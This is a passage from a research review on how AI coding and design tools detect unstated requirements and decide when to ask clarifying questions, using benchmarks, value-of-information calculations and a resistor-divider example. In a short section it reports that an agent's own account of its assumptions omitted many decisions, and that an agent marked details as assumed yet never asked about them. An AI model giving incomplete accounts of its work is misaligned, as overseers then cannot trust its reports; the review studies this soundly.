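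Some of these "errors" are mostly not caused by the model. One description calls for a circuit that detects any change in a signal, then ends by describing only changes from 0 to 1. Another omits the initial register values. The model's circuit didn't set any, but the reference design did, so the benchmark marked the model's circuit as wrong. An engineer given the same text might well have done the same as the model.

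The 13% also undercounts what specifications leave out, because Zhang and colleagues examined only designs that failed in simulation. The simulation compares only outputs, so a circuit that produced the right outputs but wasted power would have passed. The study therefore doesn't cover the unstated dimensions that matter most in the divider.

Their remedy for ambiguity is to have a language model check each description against rules about starting values, control signals and consistency, then fill in whatever is missing without consulting anybody. The defaults become more orderly but are still silent. Together with three other repair methods, this corrected 17 of the 39 designs. Even that result may overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the last one ran each circuit against tests and told the model what had failed, which could reveal the meaning the benchmark intended.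 Someone designing a new circuit would have to write those tests first, and to write them would have to think of the missing requirement.

### Why the tools guess

One popular explanation is that training rewards models for completing tasks. Ji and colleagues argue that this makes agents too ready to act, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually train research agents on complete questions. Both arguments are plausible, but neither group tested whether changing the training changes the behaviour.

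Indirect evidence suggests that training affects how often models ask questions. Ji and colleagues ran three models inside OpenCode on the same tasks with the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 38.3% of runs, Codex-5.1-mini in 10.5% and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Differences that large must come from the models. The comparison doesn't show which part of their training was responsible, and a reward for completion is only one possibility.

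It is easier to show that benchmarks reward guessing, because their scoring rules are public. Zhou and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the agent's code passes the tests, and VerilogEval compares each circuit with a reference. Neither method gives credit for asking a question. Suppose a test gives one point for the right divider and none for anything else. A tool that picks one of the three resistor pairs at random will average a third of a point, while a tool that asks about the signal speed will get zero. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour tools that guess, though none of these studies measures how strong this effect is.

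The evidence is strongest that the software around the model affects how often it asks questions. On the same tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs inside OpenCode and 31.8% inside OpenAI's own Codex program. Inside OpenCode, it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run without doing the work or asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference arises because Codex gives the model a specific tool to ask the user questions. They did not test this by removing the tool, so some other difference between the programs could be responsible. The obstacle is clearer for DR Tulu. Its public version cannot continue a conversation, so researchers had to submit each revised question from scratch and could not have replied to a clarifying question.

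Users bear some responsibility as well. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic gave as a reason for offering a mode with fewer interruptions. People might be more patient with a request for information, such as a good question about their battery, than with a request for permission. Still, a company that sees its customers clicking "yes" without reading has a reason to interrupt them less. Guessing also often works. If nearly everyone wants a model's default summary, asking about it would waste their time.

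None of these explanations applies when the tool has not noticed the gap, which seems to have been the usual case in the deep research study. This is uncertain because Wen and colleagues could classify only what the agents wrote in their reasoning and answers, so an agent that noticed the problem but did not mention it would have counted as unaware.

Results from UnderSpecBench suggest that some gaps are easier to notice than others. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but greater potential damage had no consistent effect on how often they asked. Ji and colleagues explain that an uncertain target gives the agent something definite to ask about. For example, an agent that finds four old branches can ask which one to delete. In the divider example, if the board carries two sensors, a tool can detect that "the sensor output" might mean either, but nothing in the request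 would prompt it to ask how long the battery has to last.

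## How can a tool notice what was left unstated?

If nothing in the request prompts a tool to ask about the battery, the tool needs another way to notice the omission. The simplest is to check the request against a list of what such requests usually leave out. A tool can also compare several attempts at the same design, test which questions would change the result, or simulate the design under conditions the specification leaves open.

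### Checklists

A tool can notice what a request leaves out by checking it against a list of the details that type of artefact normally needs. The one-line request for a push-button debouncer contains nothing false or ambiguous, so a tool that rereads it for mistakes will find none. With a checklist for debouncers, the tool would find that the request omits the stable time, the output level, the reset value and the output while the contact is still bouncing. It can then record beside each entry whether the user stated the value or the tool assumed it.

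A checklist for connecting any two chips might cover whether the signal is digital or analogue, how far the supplies may drift, how fast the signal changes and how much current is available. Those four entries would catch every gap in the divider request discussed so far. A general list of qualities, such as reliability and maintainability, applies to any artefact, but its prompts are vaguer.

Rajabi and colleagues graded circuit design instructions for completeness on a scale that works like a checklist. They set the scale with the example of an 8-bit counter, for which "Design a counter" scores 1 and an instruction that omits only whether reset takes priority over enable scores 4. A second model rebuilt the circuit from 4.8% of the instructions that scored 2 and 79.4% of those that scored 5. However, the grading model could find omissions by comparing each instruction with a checked description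 of the finished circuit, which a design tool would not have.

A model can build the checklist from old specifications. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for websites. Experts supplied three headings (interaction, content and style), and the model sorted details from past requirements beneath them. "Search", for example, got slots for filters and sorting rules. An interviewing agent then questioned a simulated user, a program that answers from a stored complete specification, about 101 new websites. GPT-5.1 alone uncovered 13% of the unstated requirements. It uncovered 41% with the checklist, and 69% with extra steps that ranked the slots by relevance and dropped topics the user had ruled out. For visual style, the share rose from under 1% to 55%.

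The full system still missed 31%. The checklist could not cover any topic missing from all the old requirements, because the model that built it was instructed to omit such topics.

### Comparing several attempts

A tool can find unstated requirements without a list by designing the same thing several times and looking for differences. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) is an influential early system that does this for short programs.

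One system has a language model write several programs from the user's request, then runs them all on the same test inputs. The model writes some of these inputs, and the system creates many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. If the programs' outputs match, the system delivers one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output, shows the model one from each group, and has it write questions about the differences. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the model can ask which order the user wants.

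The system flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as unclear. Ten people answered its questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants could see tests with the expected outputs while they answered. Few real users have such tests, so the result probably overstates the improvement they would get.

### When every attempt agrees

A model can write programs that all behave alike even when the request is unclear, contrary to what Mu and colleagues assumed. Richter and Papadakis showed this in July 2026 in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on programming problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and Richter and Papadakis compared the programs' outputs on the problem's own test inputs. The original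 version of each problem determined the right answer. They call it semantic collapse when all the programs behave alike, and detrimental collapse when the programs are also all wrong.

The models collapsed on 50.3% to 73.0% of the rewritten versions of 378 basic Python problems, depending on the model and the kind of defect. The collapse was detrimental on 23% to 55% of the rewritten versions, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. The rewriting made almost no difference on harder competition problems, which often include worked examples.

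One of the original problems asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. All ten of Claude's programs returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. A human programmer might well have made the same choice. Because the programs all agreed, a detector that relies on disagreement between them would miss the ambiguity.

Taking more samples helps only slowly. If a share p of the programs a model might write would behave differently from the rest, ten samples will miss all of them with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. When p is 26%, that probability is still 5%, so ten matching programs can't rule out even a fairly common alternative. Showing that p is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 samples per problem, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 problems. Even then, the samples cover only readings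 that the model might produce, which may not include the user's.

They also ran ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. Depending on the benchmark, it produced a wrong program without asking any questions for 11% to 49.7% of the problems. The questions it did ask raised the success rate on the ambiguous problems from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original wording.

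Disagreement is therefore a reason to check a specification more closely, but agreement proves little, as the five identical misreadings of the "multiple of 3" circuit show. Sampling from several models may help. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks on which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%. Some of the extra disagreement could be one model making mistakes that the other doesn't.

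### Repairing circuit specifications

Engineers rarely have a full set of tests when they start on a circuit, so Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VClare*, looked for repairs that need very little human input. For each of 156 small circuits and 53 larger ones with several modules, they altered the specification to create one version with an omission, one with vague wording and one with a contradiction. Models then wrote the circuits in Verilog, a common language for RTL code.

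The first kind of repair edits the specification itself. A model lists up to three pairs of statements that seem to conflict or to reveal a gap. An engineer picks the correct statement in each pair or rejects the pair as irrelevant, and the model edits only the wrong statement. In one example, a specification for a circuit that rotates bits contained two conflicting statements, one that a load signal replaces rotation and another that loading and rotation happen at once. The engineer chose the first, and all ten circuits written from the repaired text passed.

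The second kind compares candidate circuits instead of working on the text. A model writes ten circuits and a set of tests, a simulator runs them, and the system groups the circuits by output and ranks the largest group first. If there is more than one group, an engineer can look at the first test on which the top two differ and confirm which behaviour is right.

The table shows the percentage of circuits that passed the final tests when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the work. The first three columns of results are for the small circuits.

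| Repair | Omissions | Vague wording | Contradictions | Larger circuits, all defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| Text | 44.7 | 31.8 | 55.6 | 23.6 |
| Simulation | 58.1 | 41.3 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Text, then simulation | 52.7 | 37.9 | 59.5 | 35.4 |

GPT-5.4-nano showed the same pattern. Across the two models, the best method gained an average of 12.7 percentage points on the small circuits and 13.7 on the larger ones.

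Text repair works for contradictions because the right answer is already in the text and the engineer only has to point to it. When a value is missing, the procedure gives the engineer no way to supply it, so the model's edits are guesses. The model also has trouble finding the defect in long specifications.

The gain from simulation on the larger circuits is harder to interpret. The defects had lowered DeepSeek's score there only from 35.8% to 34.2%, yet simulation raised it to 49.8%, far above its score on the undamaged text. Most of that gain must have come from filtering out ordinary design mistakes rather than from noticing gaps. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish design mistakes from problems in the specification. Its system derives formal properties from the specification before writing any circuit. If a circuit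 later breaks a property, the system determines whether the circuit, the text or the property is at fault.

### Questions that would change the result

ClarifyGPT can also ask needless questions, because an ordinary mistake can make two programs differ even when the request is clear. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with possible questions and tests whether the answers would make any difference.

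A model proposes questions in rounds until two rounds in a row add nothing new, or until it reaches a fixed limit. For each question, it writes two plausible answers. It discards questions that do not concern required behaviour and questions that the text already answers, though for the latter it must cite the relevant passage. Then it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for one answer give the same output and at least two for the other agree on a different output. Requiring two to agree reduces the chance of keeping a pointless question because of a single faulty program. The system asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and after each answer it reconsiders which ones it still needs.

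For the divider, one such question is whether the signal carries serial data or comes from a door switch. Serial data might lead to resistors of 20 kΩ and 30 kΩ, and a door switch to 2 MΩ and 3 MΩ. When a simulator sends both circuits data at 115,200 bits per second, only the first one works, so the tool keeps the question. The tool would drop a question about battery life if it compared only logic levels, so it would have to compare current as well.

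Fang and colleagues tested their system on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026). Each underspecified task comes with a list of questions a tool should ask. They compared the system with ClarifyGPT, with a prompt that lets the model decide whether to ask, and with *Ask or Assume?* (2026), in which a second agent reviews each proposed action and asks the user if necessary. The figures in the table are averages over four models. Precision is the percentage of a method's questions that matched a listed question it had not already covered, recall is the percentage of listed questions it asked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

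| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61 | 19.28 | 25.30 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02 | 23.60 | 27.32 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59 | 28.29 | 20.37 |
| CONTRA | 45.42 | 38.01 | 41.20 |

CONTRA is clearly the best of the four, but it still missed 62% of the listed questions. The behavioural test caused some of these misses. With GPT-5-mini, removing the test raised recall from 34.56% to 38.88% but also led to more needless questions. Fang and colleagues point out that a difference may exist even when the test finds none, because the seven or so inputs may not include one that would reveal it.

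Better questions also improved the finished programs surprisingly little. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.32% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 56.10% for direct prompting. With GPT-5.5, 64.63% passed, compared with 62.50%. One possible reason is that the models would have guessed many of the answers correctly without asking.

A tool can also look for gaps after it has finished its work. Fang and colleagues wrote an add-on for Claude Code that lists the decisions behind a change to a program. One model extracts decisions from the agent's report, and a second looks for them in the request and the changed code without seeing the report. Across 40 tasks, the two models found 262 decisions, of which 116 came only from the second model, 89 only from the agent's report, and 57 from both. An agent's account of its own assumptions is evidently far from complete, though Fang and colleagues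 did not establish how many of these decisions a user would have cared about.

### Doubt about the request

Running six programs for every possible question takes a lot of compute. Having the model report how uncertain it is takes much less, but a single number doesn't distinguish between two causes of uncertainty. The design may be difficult, in which case the tool should take more care, or the request may leave something out, in which case more care won't help.

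Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two separate numbers at every step, one for their confidence that the next action will help and one for their doubt about the request. The doubt score is 0 when the request settles everything, 0.5 when at least one preference is missing, and 1 when critical details are missing. If it reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. A model designing the divider could be certain of its arithmetic and still report a doubt score of 0.5 because nobody mentioned speed.

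Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept past scores in the agent's memory.

These improvements start from a low base. An agent that asked every time would get an F1 of 0.67, because half of its questions would be justified and it would never miss a gap. The new method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. By a fairer measure, how often the agent was right about whether to ask, it scored 68% on the household tasks but only 49% on the shopping tasks, no better than chance. The extra reporting also seemed to distract the agents slightly. They completed 27.0% of tasks across all the benchmarks, compared with 28.6% with the single score.

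In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues make the same separation but assign the uncertainty to individual parameters of the tools an agent calls. This approach seems better suited to engineering, where a simulator's input file already lists most of the quantities someone has to choose.

### Sweeping what the specification omits

Engineers can look for gaps in a specification without relying on a language model's opinion. They choose a quantity that the specification leaves open, vary it over a plausible range in a simulator, and see whether the finished design still works. A temperature sweep would have exposed the weakness of Thompson's evolved circuit. Chip designers vary several quantities at once when they test a design at its corners.

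The divider request mentions a 5 V output but not how far the supply behind it may drift. A tool can sweep the supply voltage to find where the input leaves its range of 2.31 V to 3.6 V.

| Ratio | Lowest supply that reads as high | Highest supply that is safe for the pin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.62 V (−7.6%) | 7.20 V (+44%) |
| 0.60 | 3.85 V (−23%) | 6.00 V (+20%) |
| 0.64 | 3.61 V (−28%) | 5.63 V (+12.5%) |

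With a ratio of 0.50, the circuit stops working after a drop of only 7.6%, so the tool has found a missing requirement. With a ratio of 0.60, it works over such a wide range that the tolerance hardly matters. Because a gap can be serious for one design and harmless for another, the tool may need a draft design before it can judge which gaps to ask about.

A tool can sweep the signal speed to find a specific limit to ask about. At a ratio of 0.60, the 2 MΩ and 3 MΩ pair takes longer than one bit period to reach the threshold once the data rate passes about 57,000 bits per second. For 200 kΩ and 300 kΩ, the limit is about 570,000 bits per second. The tool can then ask whether the signal will ever exceed 57,000 bits per second.

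Some missing requirements never cause a failure. Switching from the largest resistors to the smallest raises the current a hundredfold, but a slow signal still gets through perfectly. To catch these, the tool also has to vary its own free choices and flag any property that changes a lot without breaking a stated requirement.

Varying one quantity at a time can also miss failures. The 2.31 V threshold is 70% of the microcontroller's supply, so it rises to 2.43 V if that supply goes up by 5%. A divider with a ratio of 0.50 still works after that change alone, or after only a 5% drop in the sensor's supply, which lowers the input to 2.38 V. It fails when both happen together, because the input is then below the threshold.

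All of these methods test only the possibilities that somebody or something has listed, whether as slots, sampled designs, candidate questions or quantities to sweep. Suppose the 3.6 V damage limit is actually 0.3 V above the microcontroller's supply, as it is on many chips. If the user switches the microcontroller off and leaves the sensor on, the limit falls to 0.3 V while the divider still delivers 3.00 V. Sweeping the sensor's supply would not reveal this problem, because the microcontroller's supply stays at 3.3 V throughout. An engineer who had lost a board this way would add the case to the checklist.

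## When is a question worth asking?

A tool that finds a gap has to decide whether to ask about it, because answering takes the user's attention and many answers would not change the design. Decision theory has had a rule for this since Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work in 1961: a question is worth asking when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking it.

### The value of an answer

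Suppose the tool can build a divider with low, middle or high resistance, but doesn't know whether the device will run on a battery or from the mains. Low resistance drains a battery, while high resistance slows the input to save power that a mains user doesn't need to save. The table gives illustrative losses for these outcomes, on a scale where asking one question counts as a loss of 1.

| Divider | Loss for a battery user | Loss for a mains user | Expected loss at 30% battery | Expected loss at 5% battery |
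|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resistance | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.05 |
| High resistance | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

If there is a 30% chance that the device runs on a battery, the best choice without asking is the middle divider, with an expected loss of 2.3. If the tool asks, it can choose high resistance for a battery user and low resistance for a mains user, and lose nothing either way. The answer is therefore worth 2.3, which is more than the penalty for asking, so the tool should ask. If the chance is only 5%, low resistance has an expected loss of 0.5. That is less than the penalty for asking, so the tool should build the low-resistance divider without asking.

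To write this generally, let L(d, t) be the loss of design d under reading t, and let y be the user's answer. The value of information is

min_d E[L(d, t)] − E_y[ min_d E[L(d, t) | y] ]

The first term is the expected loss of the best design now. The second is the expected loss after the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents, with utility in place of loss. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's value, asks the one with the largest positive result, and acts when no result is positive.

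The losses in the table are regrets, because each user's best design has a loss of zero. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) notes that expected regret equals the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of removing all uncertainty. The tool can therefore use the expected regret of its best current design as the value of a perfect answer.

Real answers are worth less than perfect ones. If the user doesn't know half the time, the answer at 30% is worth 1.15. If the user always replies but is wrong one time in ten, it is worth 1.72. Before counting the burden of asking, the value can't be negative, because the tool could ignore the answer and build what it would have built anyway.

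A tool can't get the same result by asking whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With these losses, the question is worth asking if the chance of a battery is between 10% and 75%. A tool that is 88% sure of mains power should ask, because the answer is worth 1.2, but one that is only 78% sure of a battery should not, because the answer is worth 0.88. The cases differ because draining a battery is a loss of 10, while giving a mains user a slow input is a loss of only 4.

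Choosing the question that reveals the most information has a similar weakness. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects its recommendation. Learning whether the sensor measures temperature or humidity would tell the tool a good deal about the product but wouldn't change the resistors.

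### Where the probabilities come from

The rule needs a probability for each reading, but a design tool rarely has the records to calculate one. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities. The model lists probabilities for what the user might want, predicts the answers to a multiple-choice or yes-no question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer.

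The method was tested on guessing games in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. The comparison agents either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until their confidence passed a threshold. The table shows the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash after points were deducted for the questions asked.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
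|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

This was a demanding comparison, because Dong and colleagues picked the best alternative separately for each question penalty after seeing the results, while their own method needed no tuning. Their method still did worse at the two highest penalties. At 0.20, an agent that asked nothing scored 0, so the method's questions must have lost more in penalties than they gained. The model had probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and an estimate of the chance of battery use, inferred from one line of text, could easily be less accurate than either.

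The evidence may support a range of probabilities but not a single figure. For such cases, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes calculating the value of information for every probability compatible with the evidence and comparing the resulting range with the cost of asking. If the chance of a battery is between 20% and 60%, the answer is worth between 1.6 and 2.4, so the tool should ask whatever the exact probability is. If the chance is between 5% and 30%, the answer is worth between 0.5 and 2.3, and the decision depends on the exact probability, which is unknown. Checking only the ends of the range isn't enough, because the value can peak in between, as it does here at 40%.

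### What a question costs

Assigning a single penalty to each question is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the disruption of interrupting someone, the time that person spends answering, and the delay while the task waits. The agents in the paper can also search existing records for the answer, which takes time and may fail.

In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. If it has nothing else to do, waiting for a reply wastes its time, so it may as well search first. If it has other work, it can continue while the person replies, whereas a search would delay that work. In one of their examples, the records contain the answer half the time and the person is available half the time. When the agent has one extra unit of work, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, even though the agent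 is minimising total cost. A tool that still has to draw the rest of the board should therefore ask about the battery immediately, and withdraw the question if it finds a coin cell in the parts list.

Several agents may also compete for one person's attention. In Wang and colleagues' example, an urgent task needs an answer that is probably in the records, and a less urgent one needs an answer that probably isn't. The person should deal with the urgent task first. But if a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should answer the second task's question first while the urgent task's agent searches the records. No priority score calculated from each task alone can produce both decisions. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimated how each pair of tasks would delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules. The model assumes that every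 answer is correct and that the agent knows the chance of finding it in the records, so the savings would probably be smaller in practice.

#### Corrections after the fact

Asking is also less valuable when the user can easily correct a wrong guess. Suppose a correction carries a total loss of 2, and asking carries a loss of 1. At a 30% chance of a battery, building the low-resistance divider without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. This holds only if the user notices the mistake in time. A slow serial link fails on the first test, but the low-resistance divider may take three months to drain its battery, and by then the user may have built a thousand units.

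In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for possible corrections when calculating whether to ask a question. Their system, REVOIR, generates several interpretations of the user's request, simulates the user's response to a question and to an immediate attempt, and asks only if asking has the higher net value. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. Letting the user correct answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR with a small Llama model, but increased it for every other method.

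On simulated household tasks, it satisfied more of the user's preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. Longer reasoning alone did not have this effect. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest it spent the extra effort improving its answer without considering whether to ask.

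#### Answers that arrive too late

An answer loses value as the tool does more work based on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models this by multiplying the answer's initial value by the share of the work so far that does not depend on the missing detail. The result is an upper limit, because revising finished work takes extra effort. If the battery answer was worth 2.3 at the start and half of the work so far depends on the tool's guess, the answer is now worth at most 1.15.

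Researchers tested the effect by giving agents the missing information at set points during a task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a benchmark of tasks that require software tools.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
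| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was most useful at the start, and information about input data seems to have done harm when it arrived very late. Some of these groups contained only a few combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. There were also exceptions, such as a benchmark of code repairs in which supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. In circuit design, too, the importance of timing probably depends on the kind of information. Swapping two resistor values is easy at almost any stage, but learning late that the sensor output is analogue could mean starting again.

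### Deciding without probabilities

Minimax regret does not use probabilities. The tool finds each design's largest regret under any reading, then chooses the design with the smallest. The largest regret is 10 for the low-resistance divider, 4 for the high-resistance one and 3 for the middle one, so the tool chooses the middle one. The drawback is that it makes the same choice even when a battery is very unlikely. If the probability of a battery is 5%, the middle divider has an expected loss of 2.05, four times that of the low-resistance one.

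Yang and Wang combine worst-case regret with a rule for asking in their method for structural design, consequence-guided clarification. Somebody first lists the slots and the values each could take, which together define the readings. For every reading, the method then computes a reference, the design with the lowest compliance it can find. It runs the optimizer from two starting layouts and also checks whether a design made for another reading happens to do better. The loss of design d under reading t is

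ℓ(d, t) = C_t(d) / V_t − 1

where C_t(d) is the design's compliance under that reading and V_t is the reference's compliance.

The method releases a design only if its loss is at most 5% under every open reading (one that fits the answers so far). Yang and Wang call this the release check. If any computed design passes, the remaining gaps don't matter for compliance, and the tool doesn't need to ask about them.

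If no design passes, the method chooses a question to ask. For each possible answer to a question, it rules out the readings that the answer would contradict and finds the design with the smallest worst-case loss under the remaining readings. The question's score is that loss for its least helpful answer, and the method asks the question with the lowest score. In the earlier task where the height and width of a load were unknown, this rule picks the height, because learning the width would not improve the worst case. If no design passes after three questions, the method withholds the design.

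The earlier two-spring example shows why the check compares designs instead of optimal scores. The optimal score is the same for every value of the unknown θ, so a tool that compared only those scores would never ask about θ, even though a wrong guess can cause a 229% loss. The design for θ = 0.5 passes the 5% check only if θ lies between about 0.454 and 0.546. If the user can confirm that θ is in that range, the tool doesn't need the exact value.

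### How many questions the check avoids

Yang and Wang tested the method on their 36 reconstructed tasks, treating each of the 134 readings as the one the user intended. A program answered every question exactly. The counts in the table leave out a few questions that the method always asks. A reference design here means one reading optimized from both starting layouts.

| Policy | Questions | Released designs that failed an open reading | Reference designs per case |
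|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 0 | 101 | 1.00 |
| Ask about every slot | 188 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Check only the default design | 117 | 0 | 6.09 |
| Full method | 105 | 0 | 6.10 |
| Full method, references computed when needed | 105 | 0 | 3.84 |
| Try a robust design first | 75 | 0 | 6.84 |

When the tool used a default without asking, the result did not meet the intended requirement in 65 of the 134 cases, or about half. Asking about everything prevented these failures, but 83 of the 188 questions were unnecessary.

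Most of the saving came from the release check. Applying it only to the default design, which leaves unanswered slots at their default values, avoided 71 of those 83 questions. Considering other computed designs avoided the remaining 12. The rule for choosing the best question saved no questions compared with asking in a fixed order, largely because only 11 tasks had more than one slot to choose between. On a larger set of 240 readings with more open slots, the rule led to fewer questions than either of two fixed orders. For a tool with only one or two gaps, the release check is worth building first.

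The robust design is a single structure optimized for all the readings. The optimizer minimizes the sum of the ratios C_t(d)/V_t, each raised to the sixteenth power so that the worst reading dominates the sum. Yang and Wang could apply this in 98 cases, and in 64 of them the result passed the check without any questions. The middle divider is a similar compromise. Without it, the best choice at a 30% chance of a battery would be high resistance, with an expected loss of 2.8, so having it reduces the value of the answer from 2.8 to 2.3.

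The method replaces questions with computing time. Even when it computed references only as needed, each avoided question took about 4.6 more reference designs than asking about everything, which added 169 seconds of optimization for two-dimensional tasks and nearly 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. Trying a robust design first took about seven extra designs per avoided question. If the user is available to answer, asking is almost certainly quicker. The computation makes more sense when nobody can answer, or when the answer must come from a specialist who won't reply until next week.

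Loosening the tolerance from 1% to 20% also reduced the number of questions the full method asked, but only from 136 to 92, because most designs in these tasks either did well or failed badly under another reading.

These counts come from favourable conditions. The simulated answers were always right, whereas real users misunderstand questions and change their minds. Yang and Wang also developed the method on the same tasks, using their own lists of readings, with no held-out test. The full method's zero failures follow from its stopping rule, so they don't measure how it performs when a reading is missing from the list. The references aren't guaranteed to be optimal. With better references, three accepted cases went just over the 5% limit, and finer meshes changed the decisions in three tasks. The finding that many questions are unnecessary is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

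### Questions to ask whatever the regret

Some questions are necessary even when the computed regret is zero. Reversing the direction of a single load on a structure makes it bend the other way but leaves its compliance unchanged, so the release check would never trigger a question about direction. Yang and Wang always require that question, because anyone who later calculates displacements or stresses will need the answer. They also always require questions about an unstated load angle or material budget, which they consider basic parts of the problem.

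The same thing can happen with the divider. If the tool measures regret only in current and speed, it will overlook the damage a sensor can do if it stays on while the microcontroller is off. A tool should ask about such hazards unless its calculation of regret includes them.

A tool may need to ask for permission even when it needs no more information. For example, it may be certain which resistors the user wants and still need approval before it orders ten thousand boards. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends requiring explicit approval for any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders, and limiting the agent to reversible work when nobody is available to decide. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also treats consent separately from the value of information, so a confident prediction that the user would agree doesn't count as agreement.

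Letting the agent decide which questions are mandatory may be unwise. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang allowed an agent to ask only about details it had marked as assumed. This restriction stopped needless questions about complete briefs but lost three correct outcomes, because the agent marked details as assumed and then didn't ask about them. Software could block the release of a design until someone had settled every marked detail that would change it. Yang and Wang have not tested this, and they warn that indiscriminate mandatory questions could add friction without improving the specification.

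### Asking everything at once

Yang and Wang recommend asking about every slot when answers take little effort and come immediately. The user can answer all the questions in one message, so asking about everything may take fewer rounds of conversation than asking selectively.

Wang and colleagues separate the burden of being interrupted from the burden of answering, which helps explain why. Suppose a question about the divider places a burden of 1 on the user, with 0.8 from the interruption and 0.2 from answering. At a 5% chance of a battery, the answer is worth 0.5, which doesn't justify an interruption. But if the tool is already writing to ask whether the signal is analogue, the battery question adds only 0.2, so it is worth including. Four questions in one message create a total burden of 1.6, compared with 4 if the tool sends them separately.

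Asking questions together also helps when their answers are useful only in combination. For example, the highest resistance suits a device that has both a battery and a slow signal. Learning either fact alone might not change the tool's choice, so a tool that evaluates one question at a time could value both at zero and ask neither. REVOIR has this limitation because it looks only one step ahead.

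Asking one question at a time lets a tool use each answer to choose the next question. Someone who says the sensor is a door switch, for example, doesn't need to be asked about data rates. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) compare this approach with fixing all the questions in advance. Their goal is to recommend policies for allocating housing, and they choose questions by their worst-case results. They advise adapting the questions whenever possible because this leads to better recommendations, and fixing them in advance when no computer is available or when the answers must be comparable across people. They also note that preference surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people. The four-item checklist for connecting two chips is well within that limit, so a tool could reasonably send the unanswered items in one message before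 it starts.

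## How much does asking improve the result?

A tool can only estimate a question's value before asking it, but an experiment can measure that value by comparing results with and without the answer. In recent tests on structural parts, software and formal specifications, the effect of asking ranged from correcting all the remaining errors to slightly lowering the score.

### Fifty structural briefs

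The most detailed test in engineering design uses AgenticTO, Yang and Wang's solver-checked system for structural parts. In November 2026 they reported how it handled 50 written briefs for parts such as brackets, beams and bridges. Forty briefs contained everything the model needed, and seven lacked a fact that would change the design. The other three described impossible problems, which the model was meant to refuse.

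One incomplete brief is for a robot's sensor arm with a 2 kg camera at the far end. It leaves out how the arm attaches to the robot and which way gravity pulls the camera. In one of the impossible briefs, a bracket can slide freely along a rail and the only load pushes it in that direction, so nothing would hold it in place.

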